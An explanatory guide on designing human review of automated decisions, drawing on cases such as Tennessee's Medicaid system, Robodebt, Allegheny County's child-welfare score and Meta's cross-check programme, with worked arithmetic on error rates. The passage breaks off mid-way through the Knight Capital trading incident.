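# Choosing who reviews automated decisions, and when

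## What a review of an automated decision consists of

An automated decision is one that software makes, either directly or in practice because people rarely depart from its recommendation. Public agencies use automated decisions to grant and stop benefits, banks use them to approve credit, and hospitals use them to help choose treatments. The software may use AI or only a list of fixed conditions. Reviewing such a decision means examining it with the authority to confirm, change or stop it, or to change the rule behind it.

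### One decision, from policy to appeal

A woman named Davis had kept her public health insurance in Tennessee for years without trouble. Then the state launched new software, built by the consultancy Deloitte, to decide who qualified. According to a lawsuit described by Medical Xpress (2024), the software filled in an address where Davis had never lived, her paperwork went there, and the mistake left her uninsured for nearly two months. Her hospital cancelled her procedures.

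The process behind that decision starts with the policy that Medicaid should cover everyone who meets its conditions. Medicaid is the public insurance programme that each American state runs for people with low incomes or disabilities. Officials and contractors turn the policy into rules that a computer can test, such as an income limit or a deadline for returning a form. Many systems then apply a model to estimate something that no record contains, such as the chance that a claim is fraudulent. According to the plaintiffs, Davis's loss of cover resulted from an error in a record, not from an estimate. The next steps are the decision, which ended her insurance, and its effect, which was that her procedures were cancelled. The last step is the appeal. People who lose Medicaid have a legal right to a hearing, but the judge in this case found flawed notices and barriers to those hearings, according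 to the *Case Explainer* from the National Health Law Program, whose lawyers helped to bring the case.

The enrollees sued in 2020 and won on 26 August 2024, as Georgetown CCF reported in *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024). By then, programming and data errors in a system that cost more than $400 million had caused thousands of people to lose their benefits, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People’s Medicaid*.

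### Authority, timing and evidence

People could have caught the wrong address at several points. Before launch, testers could have compared the new system's addresses with those in older records. Before her insurance ended, a caseworker could have telephoned her. Afterwards, a hearing officer could have restored her cover. Each of these is a possible review point. Whoever designs a review has to choose one, name the person or body with authority at that point (the reviewing authority), and decide what evidence that authority sees.

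These choices depend on each other. Suppose a caseworker had full power to stop the termination and an hour to think about it, but saw only the software's records. She would have found an address and the record of a mailing, with nothing to suggest that either was wrong, because the evidence she needed was what Davis knew, and that wasn't in the records.

Reviewers can also have formal authority that they are unable to use in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. The centres' advisers had formal power to override the algorithm by replacing its decision with their own. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the obstacles they faced: heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, and results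 presented in a way that made them hard to check against the individual case. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

In a September 2026 report, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for reviewers to have enough information and independence to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, discusses the report in *Human rights in the loop* and adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time they have.

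### Mistakes in the case, the model and the rule

The wrong address in Davis's file was a case error, a mistake in one person's facts. Case review, the examination of one individual decision, suits this kind of mistake because a caseworker who opens the file can correct it, while the people who write the policy never see the file. But if software keeps filling in wrong addresses, the errors will continue until a programmer fixes the software, however many files caseworkers correct. There was reason to worry about this in Tennessee. Medical Xpress quotes a court filing in which the state's director of member services conceded "some design errors".

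Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag people as suspected fraudsters and send them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they did not monitor. If they didn't reply, the system could start taking money from their tax refunds and wages without human involvement at any stage. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that a later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent, and that 44 per cent of accusations were still wrong where a person had reviewed them. The reviewed accusations may have differed from the others, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether reviewers improve decisions, but it does show that many false accusations got past review.

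A reviewer in Michigan could clear an individual claimant but could not change what the system treated as a sign of fraud. The people who maintained the system could change that, and senior managers could switch it off. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination, which left case reviewers to deal with a fault in the system that they could not correct.

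A rule error is a mistake in the policy that the system applies, so the result can be wrong even when the facts and calculations are all correct. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, requires job seekers to complete set activities in return for income support. Agencies can suspend, reduce or cancel the payments of those who persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains. In April 2022 a new law required officials to use discretion, considering the person's circumstances, before they reduced or cancelled a payment, but the software did not change. The Ombudsman found that the system still cancelled payments as soon as an officer recorded a failure, and that the officers did not consider using discretion either, Information Age reports. At least 964 cancellations were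 unlawful by July 2024, and errors cut off another 45 people after a pause, according to the Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings and restore trust* (2025).

An officer who checked those files for accuracy might have found no errors, because the job seeker had missed the activity and the record showed it. Someone more senior had to correct the problem. DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* describes how the head of the employment department paused decisions and started two reviews, one of the law and one of the IT system. Even the department's head could not correct everything alone. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), on the Ombudsman's second report, notes that the department shares responsibility for some of the recommendations with another agency, Services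 Australia.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation usually describe the reviewer's position in relation to a "loop". A human "in the loop" takes part in the individual decision. A human "on the loop" watches the process and can step in. When the human is "off" or "out of" the loop, the software runs alone. Singapore's 2019 framework for AI governance uses the term "over the loop", which *Singapore’s AI Governance Framework* (greentfrapp, 2019) summarizes as people keeping partial control and being able to adjust the system's parameters. DBS Bank chose this approach so that its anti-money-laundering model could classify transactions by itself, according to Computer Weekly.

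People use "in the loop" differently. Crootof and colleagues apply it to anyone who can intervene in an individual decision, including people whom others would call "on the loop" and people who have no real influence. They also point out that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. For example, a lift has no human operator if its task is to travel between floors, but the passenger is the operator if the task includes choosing the floor.

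In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by causal role rather than position. A person is in the loop if no decision would be made without their action, which makes their role constitutive. A person is on the loop if the decision goes ahead by default but they can prevent or alter it, which makes their role corrective. A caseworker who must sign every termination of insurance is in the loop. If terminations instead take effect unless she vetoes them within 48 hours, she is on the loop, even if she reads the same files at the same desk.

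When a reviewer falls ill, the effect depends on whether decisions need her signature or she can only veto them. If terminations of insurance need her signature, they pile up and people stay insured. If she only has a veto, the terminations go through. But if new applications need her signature, applicants go without insurance while they wait.

A gate does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. In Australia, the officer's entry set off the cancellation, so the officer seems to have been in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, yet nobody decided whether the cancellation was right. Baum and Laux accept that their definition allows this. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but provides no oversight, and a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. Part of the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept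 a system's output without looking for evidence against it.

Corrective roles also differ in when they operate. Baum and Laux call a role synchronous if the person can still act before the particular decision takes effect. The length of the delay doesn't matter, so even a weekly check of a whole batch counts, provided that the agency releases nothing until the check is over. In an asynchronous role, the person studies past decisions and changes how the system handles future ones. In an anticipatory role, the person sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on the results. This role is roughly the scheme's closest match to Singapore's "over the loop".

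### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person into an automated process, only one of which is correction. Correction covers factual mistakes, decisions that ignore unusual circumstances, and bias. A person can also provide resilience by taking over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails. Others justify a decision by giving reasons for it, protect the dignity of someone the process would otherwise treat as data, or are accountable for the result. A person can also add friction, as a rule requiring human approval of each trade would do in high-frequency trading. People in interface roles help the public use the system. The two less flattering roles are the "stand-in", who shows that the organisation has done something, whatever it may be, and the "warm body", who is there to keep a job in existence.

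A person suited to one of these purposes may be useless for another. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision must understand how the system reached it but need not be able to change it. Someone who is there to absorb the blame (a "liability sponge", a phrase Crootof and colleagues borrow) needs neither ability and only has to be present. Davis might have welcomed a call from a courteous clerk who explained what had happened, and the call would have served her dignity, but she would have stayed uninsured if the clerk's software did not let him edit an address.

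The purposes can also conflict. An organisation that uses a person to add friction wants the review to be slow, but slowness does harm when a patient is waiting for surgery. People also do not always state the real purpose. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have good reason to say that they are there to correct errors, and Crootof and colleagues object that this hides another remedy, demanding better software.

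### An invented agency

A fictional benefits agency uses software that makes 1,000 decisions each working day. 970 are right and 30 are wrong, but nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. Ten reviewers each have six hours a day for review, or 3,600 minutes in total. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple, but Michigan's record suggests that real error rates can be far worse.

The agency has to trade off the number of reviews, the delay and the quality of the decisions. If the reviewers look at all 1,000 decisions the same day, they have 3.6 minutes for each. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, they complete 240 a day, and the other 760 decisions take effect without review. If the agency instead holds every decision until it has had a 15-minute review, 760 cases join the queue each day, and after a five-day week the backlog is 3,800 cases, almost 16 days' work. The agency would need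 42 reviewers to give every case 15 minutes without a backlog.

Measuring the quality of review takes two figures, the catch rate and the number of wrong overrides. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions under review that the reviewer corrects. A wrong override is a correct decision that the reviewer changes to a wrong one. Suppose the reviewers pick their 240 cases at random, so that about seven of the day's 30 wrong decisions are among them. If they correct five of the seven, their catch rate is 71 per cent, but 25 wrong decisions still stand. If they also make three wrong overrides that day, 28 decisions are wrong after review.

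Suppose that ten of the 30 daily mistakes come from one outdated rule. At the same pace, the reviewers would correct one or two of those ten each day, and only if they recognised the rule as outdated, which the Australian officers did not. An official with authority over the rule could prevent all ten each day, or 2,500 wrong decisions over a year of 250 working days.

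## Find out whether a human reviewer improves the decisions

To learn whether review helps, an organisation needs three error rates for the same kind of case: the software's without review, the reviewers' without the software, and the reviewers' when they can see the software's output. Comparing only two of these can mislead. Suppose that reviewers at the invented benefits agency would get 60 of every 1,000 decisions wrong on their own and 40 wrong with the software's help. The software cuts their errors by a third, but it gets only 30 wrong when nobody reviews it, so review adds ten errors. If the reviewers got only 20 wrong on their own, they would be more accurate than the software, and the agency should question whether to use it.

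Accurate software makes review riskier, because it leaves so many correct decisions to spoil. Suppose the reviewers examined all 1,000 of the agency's daily decisions and had a catch rate of 50 per cent. They would correct 15 of the 30 wrong ones. If they also changed 2 per cent of the 970 correct ones, they would make about 19 wrong overrides, and the day's errors would rise from 30 to 34. Review reduces the number of errors only when

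catch rate × share of decisions that are wrong > wrong-override rate × share of decisions that are right

where the wrong-override rate is the share of correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones. With a catch rate of 50 per cent, this agency's reviewers break even at a wrong-override rate of about 1.5 per cent. If the software got 200 decisions in 1,000 wrong, they could spoil up to 12.5 per cent of the correct ones before review did harm. The formula treats all errors alike, so an agency that considers it worse to end someone's insurance wrongly than to extend it wrongly should weight the errors first.

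To measure the three rates, the agency can take a few thousand past cases and establish the right answers independently, such as by asking claimants for documents. One randomly chosen group of reviewers decides the cases without the software's output, and another group decides them with it. Both groups should have the same evidence and time per case as on an ordinary day. A sample of 1,000 cases is too small because it would contain only about 30 of the software's errors, and a drop from 30 to 25 could be due to chance. Establishing the right answers is often the hardest part. For example, a child protection agency may never find out whether a child was in danger if it doesn't investigate the family.

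### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results from different tasks, the paper expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

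The average combines two opposite results. When people decided better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI decided better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most case review.

One research team in the meta-analysis used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has picked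 the wrong species, but someone who can't spot a fake review can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI than the systems that generate text and images today. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since covered generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. They found much the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure is based on only 171 results and shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

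The update casts some doubt on the idea that better reviewers solve the problem. In the experiments that measured the AI alone, people working with the AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. The 2024 analysis had found its gain of 0.46 where people were stronger. An organisation therefore can't assume that people who outperform the software will do even better once they see its output. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but those studies may have differed in other ways, so the researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments.

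Better software can improve reviewed decisions and still make them fall further short of what the software would achieve alone. The loss of 0.54 is measured against the AI alone, and in the same experiments, people with the stronger AI still did much better than people without it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, therefore read too much into the earlier split when they infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes.

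The averages also don't show whether a human reviewer would improve a particular agency's decisions, because results varied greatly between experiments, many participants were students or online workers, and the researchers chose tasks that suited a laboratory.

### A test with hiring and lending professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who make such decisions for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Beforehand, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to repay.

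The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" models predicted an applicant's performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men and Germans. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Some chose alone, some saw a fair model's grades and some saw a generic model's. Professionals could earn more if the applicants they chose had performed better.

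The average results, in points repaid on a 100-point loan and in correct sums, were:

| Task and model | Professionals alone | Professionals with AI | AI's recommendation every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Working alone, the professionals chose applicants no better than random selection would have, and the AI's help did not improve their choices. They followed even its strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, which is the opposite of automation bias and means that people tend to disregard a system's advice even when it is good.

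The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the discriminatory ones. Without AI they had tended to favour women, and the fair models removed that preference. The discriminatory models led male professionals to favour men, and made professionals in general less likely to choose Italians. The professionals therefore rejected enough good advice to lose its benefit, and still adopted some of the discriminatory models' prejudice. Their own preferences also affected whom they chose, with or without AI.

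*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, adds interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on how their decisions turned out. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but putting the employer first is a plausible problem wherever reviewers work for the organisation whose decisions they review.

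There are two reasons not to generalise too far. The researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, so the AI's lead in the table may be too large. The professionals also saw only the information that the generic models used: each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. They told the interviewers that they could judge a person's softer qualities better than an AI could. That may be true, but the experiment could not test it because they never met the applicants.

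### Green's case against relying on review

Lawmakers often assume that a reviewer will help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

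He argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion does not help if people use it badly. London police who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies defines "meaningful" involvement. They usually count the power to override as part of it, but those judges already had that power.

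Green's second criticism is that the promise of human review makes bad systems acceptable and shifts the blame for their errors to junior staff. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defended its child welfare tool partly by pointing to its workers' willingness to use their own judgement. Michigan similarly promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. These examples show that officials use review to defend automated systems, but it is harder to establish whether they would have dropped the systems without it.

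His reading of the evidence is strongest where reviewers have little information beyond the software's output. A police officer comparing two faces, for example, sees only what is in the images. He does mention one study of the same Allegheny County tool, in which staff overrode many of its errors.

### Child welfare workers who knew more than the model

Call workers in Allegheny County decide whether to investigate reports that a child is being abused or neglected. From August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from public records about the family. It later emerged that a technical fault had given the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real entries, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong. The fault created a useful test of whether human reviewers improve decisions, which researchers could not ethically have arranged themselves.

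De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score shown on screen with the one the model should have produced for 11,802 reports. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent investigators to almost 60 per cent of the families whose score was too low, and to about 30 per cent of the others. The workers couldn't see the correct score, so they must have recognised the danger from the call or the records. The agency's later decisions support their judgement. Among the families investigated in this band, it offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, against 15 per cent of the rest.

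The workers were worse at correcting scores that were too high. Reports with the highest scores carried a flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Workers had 57 per cent of families with a mistaken flag investigated, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged families. The correct score is itself only a model's estimate, so a worker who departed from it was not necessarily wrong.

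Review worked here but failed in the hiring and lending experiment, possibly because of what these workers knew and could check. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the records themselves, including entries that had reached the model as zeros. They had also learned the job before the score existed. It is not known whether people who started after 2016 would do as well, which matters to any agency whose experienced staff are retiring.

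In a reanalysis with updated county data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues found that the workers also made less racially disparate decisions than the tool would have made alone (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, 2022).

A randomised trial in another American county gives stronger evidence about outcomes. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly selected the reported families for whom teams of social workers could see a similar score. The teams could ignore it. Hospital admissions for child injuries were 21 per cent lower in the group with the score, although the teams investigated the same proportion of families in both groups. The hospital records also covered children whom nobody had investigated, so the trial could measure outcomes for them too.

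The teams didn't achieve this by following the score, and they did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. The model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, while the teams seem to have considered whether an investigation now would help the child. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score drew their attention to matters it did not cover, such as recent changes in the family.

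The trial measured only two of the three rates, though. Letting the algorithm decide alone for one group was legally and practically impossible, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have done. They conclude that the teams with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The estimate is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions that the randomised comparison doesn't need. The randomised comparison shows only that the software improved people's decisions, not whether people improved the software's, which is what an agency that already automates wants to know.

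### Approval before adoption

Green would keep case review, but he wants agencies to stop assuming that it works. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of review is effective and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then examine the justification, and the agency would need approval before it could start. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, the agency could not use it, even with a reviewer. The Joint Research Centre's team also wants to rely less on individual reviewers, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for technical checks, organisational rules and continuous monitoring alongside them.

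An agency pays for a study only once per system or major change, while it pays reviewers every day. The invented agency's ten reviewers could complete 4,800 careful reviews in 20 working days, enough for a reasonable comparison. The agency would need 32 more reviewers to give every decision the same care permanently. For a small office with a minor tool, a full study could cost more than the errors, which is a good reason to require studies only for high-stakes decisions, as Green does.

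Delay is a more serious problem. If a tool prevents a fifth of injury admissions, each month of hearings allows injuries that the tool would have prevented, and these are harder to notice than the harm done by a bad algorithm. The best evidence about reviewers also comes from systems already in use, so it is hard to get before a system is approved. The child protection trial suggests a way around both problems. An authority could first approve a limited, randomised launch with a fixed end date, then decide about full adoption when the results are in.

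Approval in advance helps least with events that nobody foresees. A hearing before August 2016 would not have revealed a fault that appeared only when the Allegheny tool ran on live data. Anyone approving Australia's compliance software could not have anticipated the later change in the law. People's lives also vary more than any written justification can cover. So an approving body can refuse a bad system and insist on evidence about its reviewers, but someone still has to look at the cases. The approval should also lapse when the software or the law changes.

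### When to keep a reviewer

Review is most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks, and the organisation should be able to say what that information is. In Allegheny County, it was the phone call and the original records. If the organisation can name only "experience" or "judgement", the hiring and lending results are a reason to doubt that review will help. Reviewers also need to recognise which decisions may be wrong. Skill at the task probably helps with this, but given the 2026 findings, organisations should test it rather than assume it. The software also has to make enough errors for the reviewers' corrections to outweigh the damage from their wrong overrides.

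Review can also be worth having when the software predicts something other than the outcome the organisation cares about. For example, the software may predict whether a child will be removed to foster care, while the agency cares about harm that an investigation could prevent. The agency should then score all three options on the outcome it cares about, because scoring them on the software's target will count some of the reviewers' best decisions as mistakes.

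An organisation should sometimes keep review even when it fails the test. The law may require a person, in which case the useful comparison is between different ways of reviewing. A claimant may be owed a conversation and an explanation, whatever the effect on the error rate. Reviewers can also protect against rare breakdowns that an average taken in normal months does not include. Suppose that review adds four errors a day at the invented agency, or 1,000 a year. If the reviewers also noticed a faulty update that would otherwise have cut off 3,000 people, that would more than make up for the added errors. However, they might notice it just as quickly from a daily sample of cases, which would give them far fewer correct decisions to spoil.

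An agency that keeps reviewers for reasons like these should not present them to the public as proof that its decisions are accurate. If reviewers are there to explain decisions, the agency can measure whether claimants understand the explanations, and look for another way to reduce errors.

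## Choose when the review takes place

A person can review an automated decision at five points. The timing affects which errors the review is suited to catch and how much harm has already been done.

| Review point | Errors it can catch | Delay it adds | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before deployment | Rule errors, and model errors that appear in tests | Weeks or months before launch, none afterwards | None from the system, though people go without its benefits |
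| Review before a decision takes effect | Case errors, if the evidence is at hand | The queue plus the review itself | None from the decision, but waiting can do harm |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | Case errors that somebody notices in time | A fixed period | None from the decision, but waiting can do harm |
| Monitoring with power to stop the system | Faults that form a pattern, such as a sudden rise in refusals | None | Everything up to the stop |
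| Review after effect | Any kind, if the reviewer has the authority to correct it | None | Everything up to the correction |

The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, considers review most consequential just before a decision takes effect, when a person can still prevent the harm. That makes sense for an error in a single case, like the wrong address in Davis's file. It makes less sense when the rule is wrong, since someone who reviews single cases usually can't change the rule, or when the system acts faster than anyone can read.

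Approval before deployment is useful only if the people consulted can refuse. In 2020 Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Baum and Laux compare a required approval to a gate and a chance to veto to a switch. When reviewers are short of time, decisions that need approval queue, while those subject only to a veto go ahead on schedule, even if they are wrong. A delay is most useful when the affected person can use it too. If an agency writes to claimants two weeks before it ends their insurance, they can correct its records before they lose anything. Davis would have missed that letter because it would have gone to the wrong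 address, so the agency should also try a phone call or text message before it treats silence as agreement.

Monitoring adds little delay but is demanding for the person who does it. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was watching television on her phone. According to the EDPS, American accident investigators also found that Uber's design did too little to ensure she was supervising the car.

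Reviewers often have the best evidence after a decision has taken effect, because the affected person can object and the results begin to appear. But a correction at that point may undo very little of the harm. If police arrest someone a system wrongly flagged and release them after an officer reviews the case, the person has still spent hours in custody.

### A rule error in Australia's Robodebt scheme

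The Australian government began Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed benefit overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office's figures covered the whole year. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights, which officials called income averaging. If the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the Department of Human Services raised a debt, as the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) explains. The department could then deduct repayments from current benefits, use debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

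Suppose that a woman works for 13 fortnights at $1,500 each and claims nothing. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earning nothing and receiving a benefit of $500 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that claimants can earn $250 a fortnight before they lose any benefit, and then lose 50 cents for each further dollar. Her income for the year is $19,500, or an average of $750 a fortnight. If she had earned $750 in each fortnight of study, her benefit would have been $250 a fortnight lower, so averaging produces a debt of 13 × $250 = $3,250, although she was entitled to every payment.

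Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the later public inquiry points out that many claimants don't work standard full-time hours, and that students are especially likely to be affected because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

An officer who checked the woman's notice against the department's data would have found nothing wrong, because the tax figure and the division were both correct. Her payslips would have revealed the mistake, but a Senate committee found in Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* that the scheme largely left claimants to check their annual income against their fortnightly payments. The department had used tax data to look for overpayments before, but the scheme changed who did the checking, and people now had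 to disprove a debt from years earlier. The remaining officers had little reason to look closely, because their targets rewarded the number of notices over accuracy, according to the EDPS.

Even a careful officer with the payslips could have cancelled only this woman's debt, and the next notice would have used the same method. Similarly, tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the way the scheme calculated income was neither accurate nor lawful. Its report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, explains that an average could not prove a debt without further evidence.

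Officials in either of two departments could have prevented the rule error, and stopped the scheme before it began, by asking or answering one legal question. The Department of Human Services described the idea in a June 2014 minute but did not identify the law as an obstacle. That November, lawyers advised the other department, Social Services, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to the lawyers' magazine LSJ, the inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. The broadcaster SBS reports that Human Services never explicitly questioned the advice it had received about averaging.

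Ministers could have stopped the scheme later. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accuses its predecessors of dismissing or ignoring warnings from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. That is a political opponent's account, but the dates support the complaint about delay. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, five years after the legal advice, and the scheme ended in 2020. By then the government had wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or about $2,000 each. It agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement that year, but money could not undo all of the harm. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

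APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) summarises the inquiry's recommendations, including that proposals for new policies should specify whether they need a change in the law and include the legal advice. The people who approve the policy would then see the legal question. This would have mattered in 2014, because the advice existed and the problem was who saw it.

A trial before launch would also have helped. Staff had already reviewed about 20,000 files with income discrepancies for each of the years in question, so officials could have run the averaging method on some of those files and compared the debts it calculated with the ones staff had established.

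### Harmful posts that stayed online during review

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has the opposite problem because its cross-check programme adds reviews before a decision takes effect, and the delay can do harm.

Meta normally acts against a post once its software or a moderator identifies it as breaking the rules. In 2022, when the Oversight Board published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, Meta kept lists of politicians, news organisations, celebrities, business partners and others whose posts stayed online until specialised staff had reviewed them. The Board, which examines Meta's content decisions, accepted that the company needed some protection against mistakes. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99 per cent accuracy would have meant a million daily errors.

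A listed user's post could go through five reviews before Meta removed it. If any reviewer found that it broke no rule, the process ended and the post stayed up. Extra reviewers could therefore prevent the removal of a harmless post, but they also gave a harmful one more chances to stay up. If each reviewer recognises a harmful post 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, one reviewer lets 10 per cent of harmful posts stay online and two in a row let 19 per cent stay.

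Meta aimed to finish the first of the extra reviews within 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The decision on one post took 222 days. Meta told the Board that posts get most of their views while they are new, so for many harmful posts the review came after most of the damage was done.

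The best-known case involved the footballer Neymar, who posted intimate images of another person without consent. According to press reports that the Board cites, the video stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It was clear without days of specialist discussion that the video broke the rules, so Meta could have hidden it at once and reviewed it afterwards.

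For posts in general, it is harder to say whether waiting was a mistake. Over the year before the opinion, the share of listed users' posts that reviewers cleared varied between 30 and 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, the delay kept nine harmless posts online for every harmful one, but at 30 per cent, most of the posts it kept online were harmful. These ratios are right only if the reviewers were, and Meta gave the Board no evidence that it measured their accuracy.

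Cross-check had a second queue for any user's posts that an algorithm picked out as likely mistakes or otherwise sensitive. If no reviewer reached a post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision. Reviewers cleared 70 to 80 per cent of the posts they examined in this queue, so Meta was probably removing many harmless posts because it had too few reviewers to check them in time. The same shortage left harmful posts by celebrities online.

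In its response, Meta promised deadlines for reviews and plans for sudden increases in volume. It also said it already removed some extremely harmful content while review was pending. By mid-2023 it reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed users. For 90 per cent of the reviews created in the first half of that year, resolution took 96 per cent less time than in the previous six months, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. This is a large improvement, but the figure omits the slowest tenth of reviews, which would include waits like the 222 days. Meta also cut a separate list of exemptions from particular rules by 55 per cent.

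Meta refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received before it identified them, so outsiders can't tell whether the harm fell as much as the waiting time. The list-based review continues under a new name, Sensitive Entity Secondary Review, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*.

### Losses that grew faster than anyone could diagnose them

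Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose software sent customers' orders to the stock market. In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that ran this software but missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years before. When trading opened on 1 August, the old function began sending orders over and over because it no longer detected when customers' orders were complete.

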